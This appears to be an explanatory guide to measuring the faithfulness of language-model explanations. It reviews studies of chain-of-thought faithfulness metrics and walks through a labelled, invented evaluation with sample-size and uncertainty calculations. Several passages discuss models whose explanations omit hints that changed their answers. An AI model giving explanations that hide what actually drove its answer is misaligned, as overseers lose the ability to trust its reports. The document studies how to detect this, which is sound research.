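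Many researchers test a faithfulness metric on justifications that a model was forced to give, which is an easy check. Chen and colleagues, for instance, made a model justify the opposite of its answer and found that their precision score fell sharply. Passing this check shows that a metric can detect forced justifications, but ordinary unfaithful explanations may look quite different, so the metric may not detect them.

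### Whether the metrics agree

When known answers are scarce, metrics might be checked against each other instead, since two independent measures of one property should usually give similar results. Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of eight tests cast doubt on whether faithfulness metrics do. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava examined chains of thought that fail one test because they omit a hint that affected the answer. Other metrics rated many of these chains faithful, including over 50% of them for some models.

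Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A short text cannot report everything that influenced an answer, and models disclosed hints far more often when given larger budgets at inference time. This defence depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants to know why a model chose A rather than B, and the hint made the difference, leaving it out is a serious flaw even if every other reason is accurate.

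In Dhaini and colleagues' study of worked examples, disagreement changes which explanations go into the prompt. Each prompt had six examples. The tasks were ECQA, e-SNLI, detecting sarcasm, judging causes in short stories, evaluating Boolean expressions and GSM8K. The target models were GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The explanations came from people, the target model or another language model.

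Human explanations and those from another model were usually more helpful than self-explanations. On ECQA, average accuracy was 79.1% with worked examples but no explanations, 79.9% with explanations by GPT-4o mini, 77.3% with human ones and 75.3% with self-explanations. Dhaini and colleagues then tested whether choosing the most faithful self-explanations would help. They ranked the self-explanations with two metrics, one from the LExT framework and one adapted from Madsen and colleagues.

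The metrics gave opposite verdicts on about half of the explanations overall and about 48% of those for ECQA. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the two are not interchangeable. That is right for anyone who uses the labels, but the percentage does not show how far the underlying scores disagree. The researchers had turned the LExT score into a yes or no by calling the top quarter in each dataset faithful. Suppose the other metric calls a share *q* faithful. If the metrics are unrelated, they will disagree on

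0.25(1 − *q*) + 0.75*q* = 0.25 + 0.5*q*

of the explanations, which is 48% when *q* is 0.46. But if *q* is 0.73, they must disagree on at least 48% even when every explanation in LExT's top quarter also passes the other metric. So the same figure could mean that the metrics have nothing in common or that one is just more lenient. Dhaini and colleagues report that the direction of disagreement was the same for all models within a dataset, which suggests that leniency played some part. A rank correlation would have separated the two possibilities better.

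The small average gains from choosing examples by measured faithfulness hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing self-explanations at random:

| Self-explanations chosen | ECQA | e-SNLI | GSM8K | All six tasks | All except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful by LExT | +1.2 | +0.2 | +7.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
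| Most faithful by the adapted metric | +2.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Least faithful by LExT | −15.5 | +2.4 | −4.8 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Least faithful by the adapted metric | +4.6 | −3.6 | −38.3 | −4.1 | +2.8 |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much the results depend on GSM8K. Without that dataset, the gain from LExT disappears, and the explanations that the adapted metric ranked lowest helped more than those it ranked highest. Some of the averages also depend heavily on a single model. The 15.5-point loss on ECQA comes mainly from the smaller Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 23%, close to guessing among five options. The larger Llama model gained 35 points on GSM8K with the explanations LExT ranked highest, while two of the other three models got slightly worse.

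Even a consistent gain would not have validated either metric, because an unfaithful explanation can still teach a model how to solve a problem. The examples were also questions that the target model had answered wrongly, and Dhaini and colleagues had it write new explanations for the right answers. The metrics therefore scored explanations for answers the model had not originally given, and it is unclear what process such an explanation would have to match to be faithful.

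### What LExT measures

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, designed their framework for medical explanations, where a convincing but unreliable reason can do harm. Its faithfulness score is the average of three parts, each from 0 to 1:

- Question answering: a language model writes questions based on the explanation, and the target model says whether the explanation answers them. The score is the share of questions for which it says yes.
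- Counterfactual stability: a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the target model answers again after reading it. Switching to the new answer earns 1, giving no meaningful response 0.5 and keeping the old answer 0.
- Contextual faithfulness: the target model lists five words that it needs for its answer. The tester hides all of them and checks whether the model recognises that it lacks information. If it does, the tester hides them one at a time, and the score is the share of "unknown" responses.

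The question-answering part has little to do with faithfulness as defined here. A model might turn the explanation "Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard" into the question "Where do clean plates go?" The explanation answers that question regardless of why the target model chose "cupboard". "Sam puts the plates in the oven" would also score well, since it answers a question about where Sam puts them.

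Counterfactual stability measures whether the model follows the text in its prompt. Suppose the rewritten explanation says that clean, dry plates are stored in a dishwasher. A model that follows this explanation gets full marks, while one that rejects it as false gets none. In a system that explains before it answers, this could show whether the answer depends on the explanation. It is much less informative about an explanation written after the answer, because a model can readily follow a rewritten explanation and still have misdescribed its original reasons.

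The hidden-word test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it alters the input and observes the effect, as one of Madsen and colleagues' checks does. But the model lists the words in reply to a separate request, so its explanation could mention none of them and still get a high score. A model that often answers "unknown" also has an advantage. Meditron, a medical model, scored zero on one of the two datasets and 0.589 on the other, and Shailya and colleagues attribute the higher score to how often it gives that answer.

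The other metric in Dhaini and colleagues' study has much the same limitation as counterfactual stability, because both depend heavily on how readily a model's answer follows the text it is given. Madsen and colleagues asked for an edit to the input that would change the answer. Dhaini and colleagues instead edit the explanation to support another answer, give it to the model in a new session and check whether the answer changes as intended. Their two metrics therefore overlap considerably in design, and agreement between them would not have been strong evidence of faithfulness.

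### When a metric becomes the training target

Training offers another way to find out whether metrics share a common property. If they do, a model trained to score better on one should also improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, built a procedure for this, called FaithMATE:

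1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question.
2. One metric scores them, and the procedure keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring chains.
3. The researchers train the model, either to imitate the high-scoring chain or to prefer it to the low-scoring one.
4. They measure the trained model with all the metrics.

The text-based training targets were filler tokens, early answering, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. CC-SHAP was too slow for training, so it served only as a measure. The remaining target acts on the model's parameters. It trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of the chain, checks whether the answer changes, and repeats this for each step. For *T* steps, the score is

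(number of steps whose removal from the model changes the answer) / *T*.

The experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA for science and LogiQA for logic. With both datasets combined, the results were:

| Trained on | Measured by | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A text-based metric | Forgetting | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Forgetting | A text-based metric or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
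| A text-based metric | Another metric that alters the text | 96 of 144 (67%) |

The first two rows suggest that the metrics measure a shared property, since training on the text often changed what happened when the model forgot a fact, and vice versa. The third row is weaker evidence, because only 67% of cases improved among metrics of the same type, and half would improve if improvement and decline were equally likely. For example, gains did not carry over reliably between adding mistakes and paraphrasing.

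Sun and colleagues recommend forgetting as the more dependable training target because its gains carried over more consistently, but the combined counts hardly differ, at 85% compared with 83%. Their argument rests more on the sizes of the gains, which varied widely between the text-based targets. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens raised the forgetting score by 0.026, while training on early answering raised it by only 0.008. Both gains are modest on a scale from 0 to 1. Even training directly on the forgetting score appears to have raised it by only about 0.05 on OpenBookQA and 0.03 on LogiQA, judging by the reported ratios.

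The shared property may not be faithfulness, either. Filler tokens, early answering, adding mistakes and forgetting all give higher scores to a model whose answer changes easily when something is damaged, so training could raise several scores at once by making answers more fragile. A more fragile model would do worse on paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same. A useful control would be to damage a part of the prompt that has no bearing on the answer. If training also made the model more sensitive to that damage, the higher scores would be weak evidence that its explanations had become more faithful.

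*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead trains models for simulatability. A simulator reads the original question and the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answers to altered questions. Training favors reasoning that makes these predictions accurate. This rewards information about behavior rather than fragility, but it has the same weaknesses as simulatability, such as giving credit to a false reason that predicts well on ordinary questions.

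### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

The insertion tests can also serve as a training target. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If "secretly" is added to the question before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

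Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Write *I* = 1 if the inserted text changed the answer and *M* = 1 if the explanation mentions it, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 if not.

The model therefore has to mention the inserted text when it changed the answer and omit it otherwise. The insertions were either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Because the researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, a model that always or never mentions them earns only half of the possible reward.

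They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations, and measured the result with phi-CCT, the correlation between *I* and *M*. Scores started near zero. With random words they rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and with hints to 0.664 and 0.607. Scores also improved on new datasets, reaching as high as 0.691.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still didn't mention the inserted text when asked for an explanation. Detecting an influence and reporting it thus seem to require separate training. However, the paper gives the same three scores (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for the yes-or-no task with hints and for the written explanations. Such a match is unlikely, so one set may be a copying error.

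The results across types of insertion are only weak evidence of a shared property, as most of what the models learned was specific to the type they were trained on. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, which it had not seen in training. If the model mentions half of all insertions, this score means mentioning 59% of the hints that changed its answer and 41% of those that did not. Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer.

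The models may have learned to mention words, such as "secretly", that would change many models' answers, without using any information about their own processes. One could test this by training a second model on the first one's records. If the second model predicted the influential words equally well, the explanations would contain nothing that another model could not supply.

The labels make this concern more serious. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update the labels as the model changed. The trained model may therefore be rewarded for mentioning a word that affected only the original model. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If they use the original ones, a high score could come from reports that accurately describe the original model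 but not the trained one.

Scores would probably be lower in ordinary use, because phi-CCT falls when few insertions change the model's answer. A model that mentions 83% of the insertions that change its answer and 17% of those that do not scores about 0.66 when half of all insertions change the answer. If only 1.4% do, the lowest rate mentioned earlier, the same model scores about 0.20, and only about 7% of the insertions it mentions have changed its answer.

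## Planning and reporting a complete evaluation

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions by picking one of five prepared replies. Employees check each reply before it goes out, and a team wants to know whether to show the employees one-sided or contrastive explanations. The team tests both on 400 multiple-choice questions, of which the model gets 320 right and 80 wrong. The example and its figures are invented, but the formulas and the published studies are real.

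The model answers each question first and then writes both kinds of explanation for that answer. If it explained first, the two kinds could lead to different answers, and the team could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

### Purpose and foil

The employees' job is to stop wrong replies, so usefulness matters most here. Before collecting any data, the team names one main outcome, the share of the 80 wrong answers that employees reject. It also records the company's estimate that a wrong reply costs ten times as much as a needless check. A developer looking for the model's faults would instead put faithfulness first, and a publisher printing the explanations in a study guide would put correctness first.

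The purpose also determines the foil. Someone checking for errors benefits most from seeing the strongest alternative, so the team uses the model's second most probable option as the foil. This option is correct in 48 of the 80 cases where the model answers wrongly. In the other 32, the explanation compares two wrong options.

### A test for each property

To assess correctness, two people check whether each claim is true and whether the claims support the answer. For a contrastive explanation, they also check whether it gives a reason against the foil. The team assesses only the explanations of the 320 right answers, because an explanation of a wrong answer can hardly be both true and sufficient.

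To test usefulness, employees first judge every answer without an explanation. Each answer goes into one of the four cells of v_bal, the balanced score of Zhu and colleagues, based on these verdicts. Other employees then judge the same answers under each condition of the experiment. Nobody sees the same question twice, because a person who has already judged an answer may remember it.

Faithfulness needs more thought, because reasonable criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for explanations that mark or score parts of the input. Suppose an explanation marks only "washed" in the question about Sam's plates. The model may answer "cupboard" when it sees that word alone, which counts in the explanation's favor. But it may also answer "cupboard"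 when only that word is deleted, because "dried" remains, and this counts against the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend stating which altered inputs a test compares, which response counts in the explanation's favor and how the test combines the results. Evaluators then need to justify these choices based on the setting. In their case study of the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, the law and the form of the notice justified some choices but left others open.

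The team specifies two tests:

- **Edit test.** Change the fact that the explanation cites, and separately make an irrelevant change of similar length. The explanation passes if the first change moves the model away from its answer and the second does not. The score is the share that pass.
- **Prediction test.** Ask a simulator to predict the model's answers to related real questions, once with the model's own explanation and once with another model's explanation of the same answer. The score is the difference in accuracy.

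The two tests have different weaknesses. The edit test covers one fact at a time and may produce odd questions, while a false reason can score well on the prediction test if it usually accompanies the true one. Agreement between these tests is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of the edit test, which would share the same weakness. If the tests disagree, the team will report both results and treat the disagreement as measurement uncertainty, as Dhaini and colleagues advise.

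### Controls

Contrastive explanations add text, name a second option and come from the model that gave the answer. Any of these could affect the employees, so the team includes four controls:

- **No explanation.** Employees judge the answers a second time without help, which shows how much verdicts vary by themselves.
- **A shuffled explanation.** Each question gets the contrastive explanation of another question.
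- **An explanation of equal length.** The model writes a one-sided explanation as long as the contrastive one.
- **Another model's explanation.** A second model writes a contrastive explanation for the same answer and foil.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of household electricity forecasts against a shuffled control, in which the explanation was written for a different week. Two language models, standing in for readers, estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the shuffled one. None of these differences was significant. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the shuffled one. The shuffled explanation therefore raised confidence almost as much as the real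 one, though the rise was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.051).

All of their explanations concerned similar forecasts, so a mismatch was hard to notice. But an employee would immediately notice an explanation about frisbees next to a question about plates, and might reject the answer for that reason. So the team shuffles explanations only among questions on similar topics.

An evaluation needs to compare the controls on people's decisions, because satisfaction may not distinguish them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received placebo explanations were about as satisfied as those who received informative ones, but scored lower on the puzzles they were solving.

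### How many questions

Both kinds of explanation accompany the same answers, so the team compares them question by question. Only questions on which the two kinds get different verdicts can favor one over the other. Write *d* for the share of such questions and δ for the difference to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

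Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works through an example with success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of results. Here *d* is about 0.33, and detecting the five-point difference requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala also warns against the common mistake of taking the 736 that three popular formulas and calculators give for two separate groups and multiplying it by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. This gives 515, about half the correct number.

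The team has to estimate *d* in advance, ideally from a pilot study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) instead predicted the overlap between two models' results from the baseline accuracy and the expected difference. A lower *d* makes smaller differences detectable. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a gain of 3.0 points was more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the two systems 3.0 points apart rarely disagreed.

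If *d* is 0.33, 400 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 8 points. But the main outcome depends on the 80 wrong answers, which are only enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point difference in that outcome would take 1,028 wrong answers, or about 5,140 questions at the model's error rate of 20%.

It would take less work to run the model on 1,000 questions and have employees judge all 200 or so wrong answers and 200 of the right ones. This would lower the smallest detectable difference on wrong answers to about 11 points. The team would then have to reweight any overall figure, because half of the sampled answers would be wrong. It decides that only a large benefit would justify changing the system, so it keeps the original sample of 400.

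### Repeated runs

The model may give a different answer or explanation each time it runs. Suppose it answers "cupboard" 90% of the time and "dishwasher" 10%. Two runs of the same question will then differ with probability 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18%. A faithfulness test that runs the original and edited questions once each would count these changes as effects of the edit. Running each unchanged question twice shows how often the answer changes without an edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

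The team runs every question and every edited version ten times. It pairs each explanation with the answer from the same run, and it randomly picks the run that employees will see. The faithfulness tests use all ten runs.

Averaging over *K* runs reduces only part of the uncertainty. Write *V* for the variance between questions and *W* for the variance between runs of the same question. The standard error of the average is

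√[(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*].

In the edit test, *V* is 0.05 and *W* is 0.16 for the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The standard error is √(0.21/400) = 2.3 points with one run and √(0.066/400) = 1.3 points with ten. More than ten runs would add little, because even infinitely many would only reduce it to 1.1 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models' overall scores had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results by problem reduced this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

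*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behavior under study. It can also turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which averaging over runs cannot remove. Ten runs of 400 questions should not be counted as 4,000 independent results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, handles repeated runs by resampling whole questions when it estimates the uncertainty.

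### The case against faithfulness tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. The tests assume that a model's answers reveal its reasoning, and they give three reasons to doubt this:

- The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.
- A trivial change in wording or punctuation can alter the answer.
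- A model may answer from general knowledge after the tester removes the relevant words, and unnatural edits may cause behavior of their own, such as a refusal to answer.

They propose judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. Theirs is an opinion paper without an experiment.

The first two objections are good reasons to distrust a single run, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves call for tests that take this variation into account. They are much weaker against a test that reports the distribution of answers. Here are invented results for 20 runs of each version of the plates question:

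| Version | Cupboard | Dishwasher | Oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Original in lower case | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| The plates are blue | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Sam has not washed the plates | 3 | 16 | 1 |

Changing the letter case changes one answer in 20, while making the plates dirty changes 15. Randomness or sensitivity to formatting is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Mayne and colleagues also used repeated runs to show that randomness explained less than half of the shortfall in their prediction test.

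The third objection partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if the model keeps its answer after someone removes the stated reason, that is evidence against the explanation. But their concern about unnatural edits remains, and more runs will not resolve it. This is another reason to include the prediction test, which uses real questions.

They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for a developer who wants to repair the model, but too strong for the company's employees, who can check the claims against what they know about the products, however the model reached its answer.

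### Calculating the uncertainty

For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Employees spot 44 of the 80 wrong answers with contrastive explanations, or 55%, with an interval from 44% to 65%. With one-sided explanations they spot 30, or 38%, with an interval from 28% to 48%.

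The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works well for large samples, and Evan Miller recommends its general form. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if employees spotted 1 of 20 errors, the formula would give an impossible range of −5% to 15%, while the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 24%.

The two intervals for wrong answers overlap, but this does not settle whether the kinds of explanation differ, because it ignores the pairing. Employees spot 22 of the wrong answers only with the contrastive explanation and 8 only with the one-sided one. Write *b* and *c* for these two numbers. The difference and its standard error are

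(*b* − *c*)/*n* = 14/80 = 17.5 points

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √27.55 / 80 = 6.6 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 30 points. The exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.016, which is the probability that 30 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8. The team chose this comparison in advance, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. Since significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect, the true benefit may well be below 17.5 points.

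### Results that conflict

The full results are as follows, with differences in percentage points:

| Measure (invented figures) | One-sided | Contrastive | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 30 of 80 | 44 of 80 | +17.5 (4.6 to 30.4) |
| Right answers accepted | 294 of 320 | 278 of 320 | −5.0 (−9.0 to −1.0) |
| Correct explanations of right answers | 256 of 320 | 232 of 320 | −7.5 (−12.3 to −2.7) |
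| Edit test passed, average of ten runs | 58% | 59% | +1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) |
| Prediction test, lead over another model's explanation | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | −0.5 (−3.1 to 2.1) |

Contrastive explanations are more useful on wrong answers but less often correct. They probably contain more errors because they contain more claims.

The team can also conclude that contrastive explanations are not meaningfully more faithful. It decided beforehand that a difference of less than five points would be negligible, and both intervals lie within that range. A single run of the edit test would have given an interval from −3.5 to 5.5, which extends past five points and so would not have supported this conclusion. Similarly, in one of Lukassen and colleagues' comparisons, explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but they estimated only a 35% probability that the effect was negligible.

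The controls help to explain the benefit:

| Shown with the answer (invented figures) | Wrong answers spotted, of 80 | Right answers accepted, of 320 | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 272 | 0.56 |
| Shuffled contrastive explanation | 29 | 270 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 30 | 294 | 0.63 |
| One-sided explanation of equal length | 32 | 296 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive explanation | 44 | 278 | 0.67 |
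| Another model's contrastive explanation | 42 | 280 | 0.67 |

One-sided explanations raise v_bal from 0.56 to 0.63 only because they make employees more willing to accept right answers. They don't help employees spot more errors. Plain accuracy would be even less informative, since it is 81.0% with one-sided explanations and 80.5% with contrastive ones.

Extra length seems to make little difference, though the evidence for this is weaker. Contrastive explanations scored 15 points higher than one-sided ones of equal length (*p* = 0.04), but the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for comparisons with four controls. Another model's explanations work about as well as the model's own, so the benefit does not depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

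Contrastive explanations helped employees spot more errors only when the foil, the second choice, was the right answer. In those cases, employees spotted 32 of the 48 errors with contrastive explanations and 18 with one-sided ones. When the second choice was also wrong, they spotted 12 of 32 with either kind. Perhaps they would have done as well if they had seen the second choice without any reasons. The team should test this by adding a control that names the second choice but does not explain it.

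### How the purpose settles the decision

For the company, contrastive explanations stop 14 more wrong replies and cause 16 more needless checks. They are worthwhile if a wrong reply costs more than 16/14 ≈ 1.1 times as much as a needless check, and the company estimates that it costs ten times as much. Even at the unfavorable ends of both intervals, with about 4 more wrong replies stopped and 29 more needless checks, the break-even ratio would be about 8. The team therefore recommends contrastive explanations.

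The recommendation depends on the error rate. If a later model is right 95% of the time and employees respond as before, they will stop 3.5 more errors and make 19 more needless checks per 400 questions. The break-even ratio would then be 5.4, which is still below ten but by a smaller margin.

Given the same results, the publisher of the study guide should choose one-sided explanations, because they are more often correct. The developer has no reason to prefer either kind and would learn more from the edited questions, which show directly what changes the model's answers.

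### What a report must state

- The purpose of the explanations, and the main outcome chosen before the data came in.
- The model's version, prompts and temperature, and whether it answered or explained first.
- How the team chose the foil, and how often the foil was the right answer when the model was wrong.
- For each faithfulness test, the altered inputs, what counted as success and how the team combined the results.
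- Results for every control on the same measures as the explanations.
- Counts as well as percentages, separately for right and wrong answers, with intervals and the number of comparisons made.
- The number of runs per question and how much the results varied between them.
- Who judged the explanations, how well they agreed and, for an LLM judge, how well it matched people.
- Every result that points the other way.
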